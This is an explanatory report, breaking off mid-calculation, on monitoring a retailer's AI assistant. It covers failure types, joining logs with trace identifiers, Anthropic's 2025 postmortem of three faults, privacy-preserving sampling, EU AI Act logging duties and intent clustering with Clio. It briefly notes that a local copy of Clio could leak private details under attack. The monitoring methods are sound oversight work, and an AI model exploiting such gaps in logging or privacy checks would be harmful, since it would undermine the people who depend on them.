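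Annotators also agreed more often when they saw only the first-stage notes than when they saw only the conversation. On whether a conversation had failed, and how visibly, they agreed in 94% of cases with the notes and 86% with the conversation. For the walkaway, the figures were 91% and 49%. The notes probably settle many of the difficult questions in advance, so the higher figures are little evidence that the notes are right. For the earlier version, Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations and considered the labels good, but they could see the model's analysis, which makes it easier to agree.

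Another model rated similar conversations much more favorably. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label whether the AI had completed the user's main task in a larger collection of WildChat conversations. Among people who used the service on ten days or fewer, it labeled 62% to 94% of tasks complete, depending on the kind of task. Both results can be true, because an AI can complete a task and still make an error along the way. But the labels in this study were also unreliable. Two humans who judged a sample agreed on only 62% of the conversations, and many of the "incomplete" ones contained no real task, such as a chat where the user wrote only "Hi".

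Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat's users resemble the most active users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They do much more programming and creative writing than ordinary users, and less shopping. This may matter for the retailer, because whether a failure is visible seems to depend on the user's skill with AI. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had a model rate how skilfully people used the AI in about 21,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 to 2025. Among the least skilled users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most skilled. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the model counted refining requests and questioning answers as signs of skill, and these also make failures visible. Even so, a retailer that relied on complaints would hear mostly from customers who challenge the AI's answers.

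The original conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. In the earlier version of the study, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed about 1,000 of the failures and predicted that 94% would probably or definitely persist with a much more capable model. It attributed most of them to the AI's behavior, especially answering when it should have asked what the user meant. This was a model's opinion about a hypothetical case, and a later test gives reason to doubt it. When Potts and Sudhof re-ran a sample with 2026 models, some failures became much rarer. But the original users never saw the new replies, so a re-run cannot show whether people would notice the remaining errors.

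The retailer can therefore use the eight types as ideas for its own list of failures, but it should not rely on the percentages. It needs to measure the rates for its own customers and current model.

### Matching each failure to a signal

Some signals come from the customer's behaviour. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) lists stopping, interrupting, abandoning, correcting and rephrasing as signs of dissatisfaction with a voice or chat assistant. These signs suit failures that the customer notices, but are of little use for a confidence trap, in which the customer is content. Even people who notice a failure may not correct the AI. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) tended to withdraw or start again when the AI lost track of their goal. A second conversation on the same subject can then be more informative than anything in the first.

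The pairings in the table are based on the definitions of the eight types and are a starting point for the retailer to test. Several of the signals are outside the conversation, in policy documents, phone records or the till system.

| Failure type | Signal most likely to show it | Blind spot of that signal |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The reply contradicts the current policy or order record | Facts for which the retailer has no record, or only an outdated one |
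| Silent mismatch | The customer soon contacts the retailer again about the same item | Customers who give up, or who ask in a shop that keeps no record of the question |
| Drift | Replies move further from the customer's first request | Customers who changed the subject on purpose |
| Death spiral | Near-identical replies to repeated or reworded requests | Customers who restart in a new chat; a correct refusal, repeated to someone who rejects it, looks the same |
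| Contradiction unravel | Two statements in one conversation cannot both be true | Contradictions between separate conversations |
| Walkaway | The last request remains unmet, and a phone call or new chat follows | Customers who never return, whether satisfied or not |
| Partial recovery | After a correction, part of the original request is still unanswered or wrong | Needs that the customer never stated |
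| Mystery failure | A person reads a random sample and checks later outcomes, such as refused returns | Rare failures that the sample misses, and outcomes that nobody records |

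## Joining logs that are split across systems

Several signals in the last table, such as a second phone call or a refused return, are recorded outside the assistant's logs. To use them, the retailer has to work out which records concern the same customer and question, and other companies may hold some of those records.

### The path of one request

When the customer asks about her sale coat, the chat window on the retailer's website sends her message to a router, a program that decides which model will answer. The router gets passages from the returns policy through a search service and looks up her order. It then sends all of this with her message to the model company, whose servers generate the reply. She could press a rating button, which a software supplier runs, or phone the support desk, which the retailer has outsourced. The table shows who would hold each record in this invented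 case.

| Step | What the record contains | Who holds it | Number that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window (the app) | Question, reply, time | Retailer's web team | Chat number |
| Router | Model called, instructions and settings sent | Retailer's AI team | Request number |
| Retrieval | Search words, documents found | Search supplier | Query number |
| Order lookup (a tool) | Purchase date, sale price | Retailer's order department | Order number |
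| Model server | Group of servers, software version, errors | Model company | Response number |
| Rating button | Thumbs up or down, comment | Survey-software supplier | Browser code |
| Human support desk | Agent's notes, result of the call | Outsourcing company | Ticket number |
| Shop till | Refused return | Retailer's shops | Receipt number |

The retailer has records of both the wrong reply and the refused return, but different departments keep them under different numbers. The model company knows which servers wrote the reply, but not which returns policy is current or that the shop refused to take the coat back.

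Gaps like these cause trouble even inside one company. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, e-commerce and other industries. In four of the seven sessions, participants said that missing measurements at the boundaries between systems kept them from making sense of alerts. Without measurements from the steps before an alert, they couldn't tell what had caused it, and without measurements from the steps after it, they couldn't tell whether it mattered. One participant spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in how source data came in. Most of the study's cases involve predictive models rather than chatbots, but a chatbot's chain of components is hardly shorter.

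### A minimal joined record

For each request, a joined record combines the information the retailer needs to find out what happened and whether the answer helped. The values below are also invented.

| Field | Coat conversation | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | One code for this question and its reply | Linking every step behind the reply |
| Session identifier | Chat 88213 | Finding the messages before and after |
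| Task identifier | Return of the coat in order 5512 | Linking the chat to later calls and shop visits |
| Time | 12 May, 14:02:11 | Checking which policy and software applied |
| Model version | The version requested and the one that answered | Comparing replies before and after an update |
| Prompt version | Standing instructions, version 41 | The same, for a change of instructions |
| Settings | Temperature 0.3 (how much chance enters the choice of words) | Repeating the request under the same conditions |
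| Server pool | Unknown to the retailer; response number kept instead | Letting the model company look it up |
| Tool results | Last Christmas's returns policy; order marked as sale | Finding out where the error came from |
| Feedback | None | Linking a complaint to its cause |
| Later outcome | Return refused on 14 June | Providing ground truth |

The text of the question and reply is left out of the table so that the retailer can store it separately, under the same request identifier, and let fewer people see it.

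The task identifier is the hardest field to fill, because no component creates it automatically. A customer may ask about a coat and a late parcel in one chat, or about a single coat in three chats and a phone call. An order number and item number together work for logged-in customers. For anyone else, the retailer has to guess which records belong together from the product and the time, and it should mark the link as a guess.

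Logged versions need to be easy to compare with results. A participant in one of Leest and colleagues' sessions said the team tracked configuration versions, but nobody automatically compared them with sudden changes in the results. If the prompt version and the refused return are in the same record, an analyst can use a single query to compare refusals under versions 40 and 41.

### How a trace identifier travels

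The request identifier in the table is normally a trace identifier, which each component passes to the next. On the web, it usually travels in a header, a line of technical information sent with a request. *Observability in 2026*, an article for software developers, names `traceparent` as the most common header for this purpose. The World Wide Web Consortium's Trace Context standard specifies that this header contains a format number, a 32-character trace identifier, a 16-character identifier for the span that made the call, and a marker showing whether the caller may have kept its own record.

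For the coat question, the process runs as follows.

1. The retailer's web server receives the question, generates a random trace identifier and opens the first span.
2. It calls the router and puts the trace identifier and its own span identifier in the header.
3. The router keeps the trace identifier, creates a new span identifier for its own work and notes the web server's span as the parent. It then does what the web server did whenever it calls the search service, the order system or the model company.
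4. Each component sends its spans to a central store, where software groups them by trace identifier and uses the parent links to rebuild the order of events.

The parent links matter because the clocks of different machines rarely agree exactly. If the search service's clock runs half a second fast, it may appear from the timestamps that the service finished after the model replied, but the links still show which component called which.

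The trace is incomplete when a company ignores the header or doesn't share its spans, as is usually the case with outside model companies. The router should then save the response number returned with the reply. A customer may press the rating button two minutes after the reply, which creates a new request with a new trace identifier, so the button must also send the identifier of the rated reply. Phone calls and shop visits carry no header, so only the order or receipt number can link them to the chat.

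Older programs may write logs without a trace identifier. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* for October 2026 describes a tool that can add one to the logs a company's services already write. The tool works on Linux and, according to OpenTelemetry, doesn't require engineers to change the programs' source code. It can't add identifiers to logs on another company's machines.

### The state of OpenTelemetry's conventions

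A shared identifier links records but doesn't make them comparable. One component may record the model's name as "model" and another as "engine". OpenTelemetry's conventions define common names for such fields.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* provide fields for much of the joined record, including the conversation, the model requested, the model that answered, the temperature and the response number. The fields for a model call don't include the prompt version, the server pool or the later outcome, so the retailer would have to add them.

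The standard fields also leave out the text of the instructions, the question and the reply unless an operator chooses to record it. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes the same default for tool results. A retailer that installed the standard monitoring tools with their default settings would therefore have no record of what the assistant promised its customers. OpenTelemetry warns that questions and replies are likely to contain personal data.

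OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still unfinished. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) declared OpenTelemetry as a whole ready for widespread production use in May, but Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) found in August that the part for generative AI still had the status "Development" and no official release. The project had moved this part to a separate repository in June, which lets its maintainers work at their own pace, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). Datadog's monthly summaries up to October mention no stable version.

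Frequent changes to OpenTelemetry's conventions can break a monitoring system. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.40 added a span for retrieval, and version 1.41 changed how spans for tool calls are named. A chart that groups requests by the old field would go blank after an upgrade. To prevent this, OpenTelemetry asks makers of tools that follow version 1.36 or older to keep the old format unless the operator chooses the new one, but two parts of the same assistant may then record the same fact under different names.

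Fitting a new AI framework to the conventions also takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work while engineers review the results. In the meantime, the retailer could use the conventions where they fit, translate all field names in one place, and store the version of the conventions with each record. An engineer should also inspect some raw records, since a library can use the right field names but store values in the wrong form.

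### Records that go missing

Even when every component uses the same identifier and the same names, some records never arrive. Suppose that five components each keep 97% of their records and that the losses are independent. All five records would then exist for 0.97⁵, or about 86%, of requests. If each of the 100,000 daily conversations contained one request, about 14,000 would be missing at least one record. With eight components, 78% of requests would have every record. For 99% of requests to have every record with five components, each component would have to keep 99.8% of its records.

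Record losses are often not independent. If all five components send their records through one overloaded program, they may lose records of the same requests, and up to 97% of requests would still have complete records. In the worst case, no request loses more than one record and 85% have complete records, slightly less than if the losses were independent.

Which requests are missing matters more than how many. A component may crash before it writes its record, and a customer who gives up on a slow reply may close the window before her browser sends anything. The telemetry system can fail in the same circumstances. *OpenTelemetry Collector*, an engineer's blog post about the program that gathers and forwards records, describes how the Collector can quietly drop spans when it runs short of memory, just when engineers need them to understand an incident.

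Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 conversations fail, and that the retailer has complete records for half of the failures and 87% of the other conversations. It then has complete records of 1,000 failures and 85,260 other conversations. Overall, 86% of records are still complete, but the failure rate among them is 1.2% instead of the true 2%. An analyst who discards incomplete records would greatly underestimate how often the assistant fails.

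The retailer should therefore keep incomplete records, mark what is missing and count the gaps. If the chat window handled 100,000 requests and the search service recorded 97,000, someone should find out whether the other 3,000 needed no search or their records were lost. OpenTelemetry pointed out in a November 2026 post that an empty dashboard can likewise mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Such gaps can go unnoticed. One participant in Leest and colleagues' study recalled that a team took a few months to notice that a filter had excluded a quarter of its data.

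Some AI use is never recorded in the employer's logs. Rao and colleagues mention employees who use AI services through personal accounts even though their employer provides an approved tool. If a retailer's support agent pasted a customer's question into a private chatbot account and read the customer the answer over the phone, the retailer's ticket would show only that the agent had answered.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

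In early August 2025, users began reporting that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was giving worse answers. Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and began investigating only in late August, as the reports became more frequent. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three separate infrastructure faults had overlapped.

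| Fault | Began | Models | What went wrong | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Requests went to servers set up for another purpose | September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious errors in code | September 2 |
| Faulty word selection | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

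The misrouting sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), and those requests got worse replies. At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

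About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each person sends many. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But the routing was "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. Some users therefore got a series of poor replies while others noticed nothing. The misrouted share of requests also varied by where customers bought access, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

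The second fault came from a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in the context. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 produced corrupted text until August 28, and Sonnet 4 did until September 2. Neither this fault nor the third one affected customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms.

The third fault, which had a longer history, affected how the software chooses tokens. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one of the more likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes lost the most probable token, because steps of the calculation that used different numerical precision ranked different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after correcting the precision,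 because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. For certain combinations of model configuration and number of requests processed together, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. Anthropic later replaced it with an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

### Why the diagnosis took weeks

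Anthropic tested its models on benchmarks, checked samples by hand and released changes to small groups first. These checks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still finishes the task. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

Its privacy rules slowed the investigation. They limit how and when engineers may look at conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the conversations they needed to reproduce a fault.

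The reports were confusing because each fault had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. Anthropic knew that complaints were increasing online but had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately suspected the routine traffic change made that day.

A joined record would have helped most with the misrouting. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of normal replies and 4% of misrouted replies lead to a complaint. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall complaint rate rises from 2% to 2.016%, which nobody would notice. Even with 16% misrouted, it reaches only 2.32%. But if each complaint is linked to the server pool that produced the reply, the misrouted requests have twice the complaint rate of the others from the first day, although it could take some time to collect enough complaints to be sure.

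The record would have helped less with the faulty word selection. It could have narrowed the bug to a type of chip and a software version, but the bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had debugging tools on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution.

In response, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and planned to run them continuously on its live systems. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy. The postmortem gives the share of requests that went to the wrong servers but doesn't measure how much worse the replies were, so the total harm to users is unknown.

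### What the developer and the deployer can each see

A retailer that ran its assistant on Sonnet 4 in August 2025 could not have found the misrouting in its own logs, which would have shown the same model name before and after the fault. The developer, the company that makes and runs the model, had the information about server pools. The retailer was the deployer, the company that uses the model to serve customers. It could have noticed worse answers, but it might have spent days searching its own documents and instructions for the cause.

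The developer has the opposite problem. Rao and colleagues quote a finding from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey of AI companies' openness, that developers do not know how customers use their models unless deployers monitor that use and share what they learn. Sharing logs is difficult because they may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully pass on without consent, and because contracts with business customers may forbid sharing them. Companies also have reasons to withhold embarrassing information.

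But the two sides can exchange useful information without exchanging conversations. The retailer could send the model company a list of response numbers, each with the time and a short label such as "wrong language" or "ignored the document". The model company could look up which server pool produced each response and report that most failures came from the same pool. For this to work, the contract should require the model company to return a response number and exact model version with every reply, keep the matching records for an agreed time, and announce changes that could affect the answers. The retailer needs similar terms with its search supplier and its support desk, which hold other parts of the record.

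*Position*, by Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, makes a related proposal that governments combine data from across whole countries on how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and which incidents and effects follow. Privacy and commercial secrecy would cause at least as much difficulty at that scale.

### Sampling, retention, redaction and access

The retailer doesn't have to keep every record. If each of five components independently saved a random 10% of its records, the retailer would have all five records for only one request in 100,000, or about one a day. The first component should therefore decide whether to keep a request and pass that decision on in the header. But it has to decide before anyone knows whether the answer will be good. Tail sampling instead holds all of a request's spans until the request ends, then keeps them if there was an error or unusual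 delay. That improves the choice, but the coat conversation would still look normal at that point, five weeks before the shop refused the return.

It is safer to keep the small fields, such as identifiers, versions and document numbers, for every request and to sample only the text. At an illustrative 2 kilobytes per request, these fields would take up about 200 megabytes a day, so storage costs are no reason to discard them. The retailer could keep the text of every conversation with a complaint and of a random 5% of the rest. Analysts must keep the two groups separate when they estimate failure rates, because combining them would over-represent complaints and make the assistant look worse than it is.

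How long to keep records depends on how late the evidence of a failure arrives. The customer asked about her coat on 12 May, and the shop refused the return 33 days later. If the retailer deleted conversations after 30 days, the text would be gone before anyone had a reason to read it. Keeping conversations for 90 days would cover most returns, and the retailer could keep the small fields longer. It also needs to keep old versions of the returns policy and the assistant's instructions, or the version numbers in the record will refer to documents that no longer exist.

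Redaction means removing or replacing personal details, preferably before storage. A program can find email addresses and card numbers fairly easily, but it may also delete the order number that links the chat to the refused return. One solution is to replace the order number with a code computed from it with a secret key. The same order always produces the same code, so the records still match, but someone without the key can't recover the number. This lowers the risk but doesn't make the data anonymous. Rao and colleagues point out that timestamps and details of activity can identify a person even when an identifier reveals nothing, and that software that searches for personal details mostly misses sensitive subjects such as sexual content.

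Anthropic's experience is most useful for deciding who should have access. Its strict limits protected users' privacy but made it harder to find faults that were harming them. Giving every engineer access to every conversation would solve that problem but sacrifice privacy. The retailer could instead let engineers on duty see the small fields at any time and open the text only under stated conditions. For example, they could open it if the customer agreed when she pressed the rating button, or if a second employee approved the request for a specific investigation, with a time limit and a log of who read what.

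Invisible failures produce no complaints, so a few trained reviewers need access to a random sample of redacted conversations, in addition to the conversations that complaining customers give them permission to read. Analysts studying broad patterns of use can read fewer individual conversations if they use tools that group similar ones and show only summaries.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires some of this work for high-risk systems. These include systems that companies use to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. A shop's AI assistant that answers questions about returns would not normally count as high-risk, but it probably would if it also decided who could buy on credit.

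The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. A retailer that builds an assistant on another company's model and runs it under its own brand can be both.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them to record events automatically (Article 12) and to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws set a different period (Article 19). Providers must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime (Article 72) and report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them (Article 73). Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and keep the logs they control for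 at least six months (Article 26). The Act makes each side responsible for the logs it holds but does not require them to join those logs into one record for each request. Data protection law still limits what personal data the logs may contain and how long a company may keep it.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A company planning its logs should therefore check the current consolidated version of the Act for the date that applies to its system.

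## Working out what users intended

Even a complete record of a conversation leaves out what the customer wanted. Suppose someone asks the retailer's assistant, "When does the shop close on Sunday?" The literal request is for a closing time, and most readers would infer that she is planning a visit. If an employee asked her, she might say that she wants to collect an online order. The collection desk closes two hours before the shop, so "Six o'clock" answers her literal question correctly, but she could arrive to find the desk shut.

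*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between what a programmer explicitly asks for (instructions) and what the programmer actually wants (intentions). It does not judge users' deeper preferences or values, because chat logs cannot reliably support such judgements.

The assistant's interpretation of a request may also differ from what the user meant. In an example from *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), an assistant asks a traveller which departure time works, and the traveller replies, "Not before 6 p.m." The assistant reverses the meaning and keeps only flights before 6 p.m., which excludes the one the traveller wants. The conversation up to that point would be the same if the assistant had understood, but a log of the search filter it sent to the booking system would show the mistake. This is another reason to record the requests an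 assistant sends to its tools.

### Fixed categories

The simplest way to study intent on a large scale is to write a list of categories and have a language model assign each message to one. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, did this for one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. They sorted the messages into 24 categories, grouped into seven topics, and separately into three types of intent. "Asking" messages seek information or advice (49%), "Doing" messages request a piece of work such as an email (40%), and "Expressing" messages do neither (11%).

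The classifier also received up to ten earlier messages, because many requests make no sense alone. For example, "10 more" is clear only with the earlier request for three cultural activities to do with teenagers.

Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly observe the ground truth about intentions. Instead, they compared the model's labels with those of three human annotators on 149 public WildChat messages. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

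kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people labelled the retailer's messages at random, each choosing "orders" 90% of the time and "other" 10% of the time, they would agree on 82% of the messages, but kappa would be 0. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) reports kappa alongside raw agreement because some types of health question are much more common than others. Tang and colleagues report only raw agreement, since kappa can be misleadingly low when most items fall into one category. The retailer should calculate both raw agreement and kappa.

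For intent, agreement (kappa) between the model and the annotators' most common label was 0.74, compared with an average of 0.60 between pairs of annotators. For topic, the figures were 0.56 and 0.47. The comparison may favor the model because taking the most common label cancels out some individual annotators' mistakes. More importantly, the annotators were also guessing from the text, and nobody asked the people who wrote the messages what they intended.

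Designing good categories for a classifier takes more work than running it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) points out that OpenAI's "Seeking Information" category covers everything from interpreting symptoms to celebrity trivia. This is a different study with the same title, and it uses conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For Microsoft's workplace assistant, *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined categories that a model had derived from WildChat with others that product managers had chosen. The retailer could start from the three-level scheme in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025), which was built from 1,193 conversations, and add its own entries, such as "collect an order". But a fixed list has no category for a use that nobody thought of, so those messages end up under "other" or, worse,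 in a category that nearly fits.

### Clustering with Clio

Clustering groups similar conversations first and names the groups afterwards. The best-documented system is Anthropic's Clio, which works in five steps (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

1. Extracting features. Clio records several "facets" of each conversation. A program counts the messages, for example, while a small model writes a sentence about what the user asked for.
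2. Clustering. Another model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sets a chosen number of centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats. There can be thousands of clusters.
3. Describing. A larger model reads a sample of the sentences in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
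4. Arranging in a hierarchy. A model groups the clusters under broader headings. A typical run might have 1,000 clusters under 100 headings, and those under 10.
5. Exploring. Analysts browse the result as a map or a tree, and can colour it by another facet, such as language.

Four privacy checks run alongside these steps. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to omit private details, and so does the model that describes the clusters. Clio drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

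Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, which is one day of the retailer's traffic. Reading and summarising the conversations accounted for $45 of this.

Clio's developers tested its accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations, which Claude wrote in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio formed its own clusters and then assigned them to the 20 topics, placing 94% of conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language, but fell to 84% on a second set of conversations about harmful subjects. These tests were probably easier than classifying real conversations, because each artificial conversation was written to fit one topic and Clio had the list of topics when it made the final assignment.

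Staff also checked 200 summaries of real conversations by hand and judged 96% of them accurate. The most common fault was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation. They also found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster. In a privacy test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

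These accuracy figures all concern what a conversation was about. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio "cannot definitively determine user intentions behind a request", which they class as a fundamental limitation, unlike errors that better models might reduce. A person's real aim may differ from how they present it, and Clio has no record of what they do after the conversation. For example, Clio could accurately put the question about Sunday closing in a cluster called "shop opening hours" without revealing anything about the parcel.

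### Lessons from wider use

Anthropic later renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Results depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the original conversations. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

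Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains several of these errors. A model that must answer a question about every conversation will invent some answers. Asked about users' attitudes to running, it might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running. It also tends to choose the least charitable description, such as "overconfidence" for a correct answer without caveats. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and the roughly 10% of conversations that cover several topics each get only one label. Anthropic therefore recommends classifiers for measuring how common something is, and clusters for understanding what each category contains. The retailer could use clusters to discover that people ask about the collection desk, and then add a category to count those questions.

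The privacy protections are also open to dispute. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that a local copy of Clio could leak sensitive details under deliberate attack, though Anthropic considers such attacks impractical against its live system. Auditors from Imperial College London spent two weeks on the pilot's published data and could not identify any user. *Urania* (2025) offers a stronger guarantee, differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. *Urania* describes clusters only with keywords that many conversations share, so its descriptions are less detailed than Clio's.

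### Asking users

Only the user can confirm a goal, but asking takes up their time, and the answer may soon be out of date. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026) had computer science students on a four-month project choose an intention, such as debugging, before each conversation with a chatbot. Two of the researchers then labelled every message in 135 of these conversations and noted which did not match the stated intention.

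A mismatch may only mean that a student chose carelessly, but people also work out what they want as they go. Tang and colleagues note that programmers rarely give a coding agent a complete specification at the start and often change direction when they see what it produces. The Stanford group in Anthropic's pilot found that friction with the AI was common and often productive, because people clarified their requests in response to unsatisfactory attempts.

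When two likely goals need different replies, the assistant should therefore ask the customer which one applies, for example, "Are you visiting the shop or collecting an order?" This helps the customer and records a confirmed goal. To check its classifier more generally, the retailer could ask a random 1% of customers a short question about their goal. If 200 of the 1,000 people asked each day answered, and the classifier matched 85% of their answers, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. That margin covers only random sampling error, and the 800 who didn't answer might have had different goals.

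Researchers can use longer interviews to learn why people use a system as they do. Anthropic uses an AI interviewer for this and may combine the answers with aggregated summaries of participants' use of Claude. A retailer could interview a few dozen customers this way, but not the thousands it would need to measure how common rare goals are.

### Finding a mismatch between goal and answer

One approach is to label what the user wanted and what the AI did separately, then compare the two. *Working with AI* (2025) did this for Microsoft's Bing Copilot, using a US government list of work activities. In 40% of conversations, the user's goals and the AI's actions had no activity in common. Most of these need not be failures. For example, if a customer wants to return a coat and the assistant explains how, their activities differ, but the explanation may be what she needs.

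The retailer could use three models to compare the customer's goal with what the reply enables the customer to do. The first would infer the goal from the customer's messages alone, so that a fluent reply doesn't influence it. The second would read only the reply and state which question it answers. The third would judge whether that answer is enough to achieve the goal. Each should be able to answer "cannot tell", for the reason Anthropic gives. For the question about Sunday closing, the first model should give that answer or list both a visit and a collection. A person could then review the cases in which the reply serves only one of the likely goals. This would find some silent mismatches, but it would miss any goal that the first model did not infer.

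Users' later messages provide stronger evidence of what they intended. Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 sessions with AI coding agents for moments when a programmer corrected the agent or objected. The agent had misread the programmer's intent in 27% of the 16,118 episodes they kept. In 44% of those cases, the request had left out something important, as when a programmer who wanted numbered pages asked for "pagination" and got an endlessly scrolling list. The 44% is approximate because a model labeled the causes, and its labels matched the experts' in only 72% of a test sample.

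The method also needed a strict second check. This check rejected almost half of the 29,896 episodes that a language model had identified in the first pass, often because the programmer had expressed no dissatisfaction or the log lacked the necessary context. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine. The method still can't detect requests the agent misread if programmers fixed the results themselves without telling it.

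A second message may also mean that the customer has changed her mind. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) therefore used two models from different families to judge whether later messages repair, revise or change the original request. Only a repair, such as "No, I meant the collection desk", is evidence that the assistant misread the customer. "What about Monday?" revises the request, and "Do you sell umbrellas?" changes it.

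Signs of trouble are easier to act on when combined with users' goals. According to ZenML's *Building Reliable AI Agents Through Production Monitoring and Intent Discovery* (2025), a summary of a talk by the monitoring company Raindrop, "user frustration" alone gives a team little guidance, but a team can investigate frustration among people asking about pricing. Raindrop sells software for this purpose, and the summary includes no test of how well it works.

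### Uses that nobody tested

When Anthropic released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, its staff knew they couldn't anticipate every use. They ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude operated a computer and used the results to refine their safety measures.

The retailer could do something similar by comparing its live clusters with its test questions. It would turn the test questions into embeddings with the same model, then list the live clusters that are far from all of them. One such cluster might contain customers asking whether a skin cream is safe to use with a prescription medicine. The retailer never tested this question, so it doesn't know how often the assistant answers it correctly. An employee should review these clusters in order of possible harm as well as size.

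Rare uses are harder to find, because Clio reports only patterns that many conversations share. If 20 customers a day asked about medicines and the minimum cluster size were 50, no daily run could show them as a separate cluster. A weekly run would include 140 such conversations, which might form their own cluster or be grouped into a larger one about skin care. For dangerous subjects, the retailer should also search conversations for words such as "prescription" and "pregnant".

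### When the mix of uses changes

An assistant can get worse overall without any change to the model if customers start asking harder questions. The live mix of questions may also differ from the mix the retailer expected and used to test its assistant.

| Type of question | Accuracy | Share in tests | Share in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 95% | 60% | 45% |
| Returns | 90% | 30% | 30% |
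| Other | 60% | 10% | 25% |

Overall accuracy is the average of the three accuracies, weighted by their shares:

Tests: 0.60 × 95% + 0.30 × 90% + 0.10 × 60% = 90%

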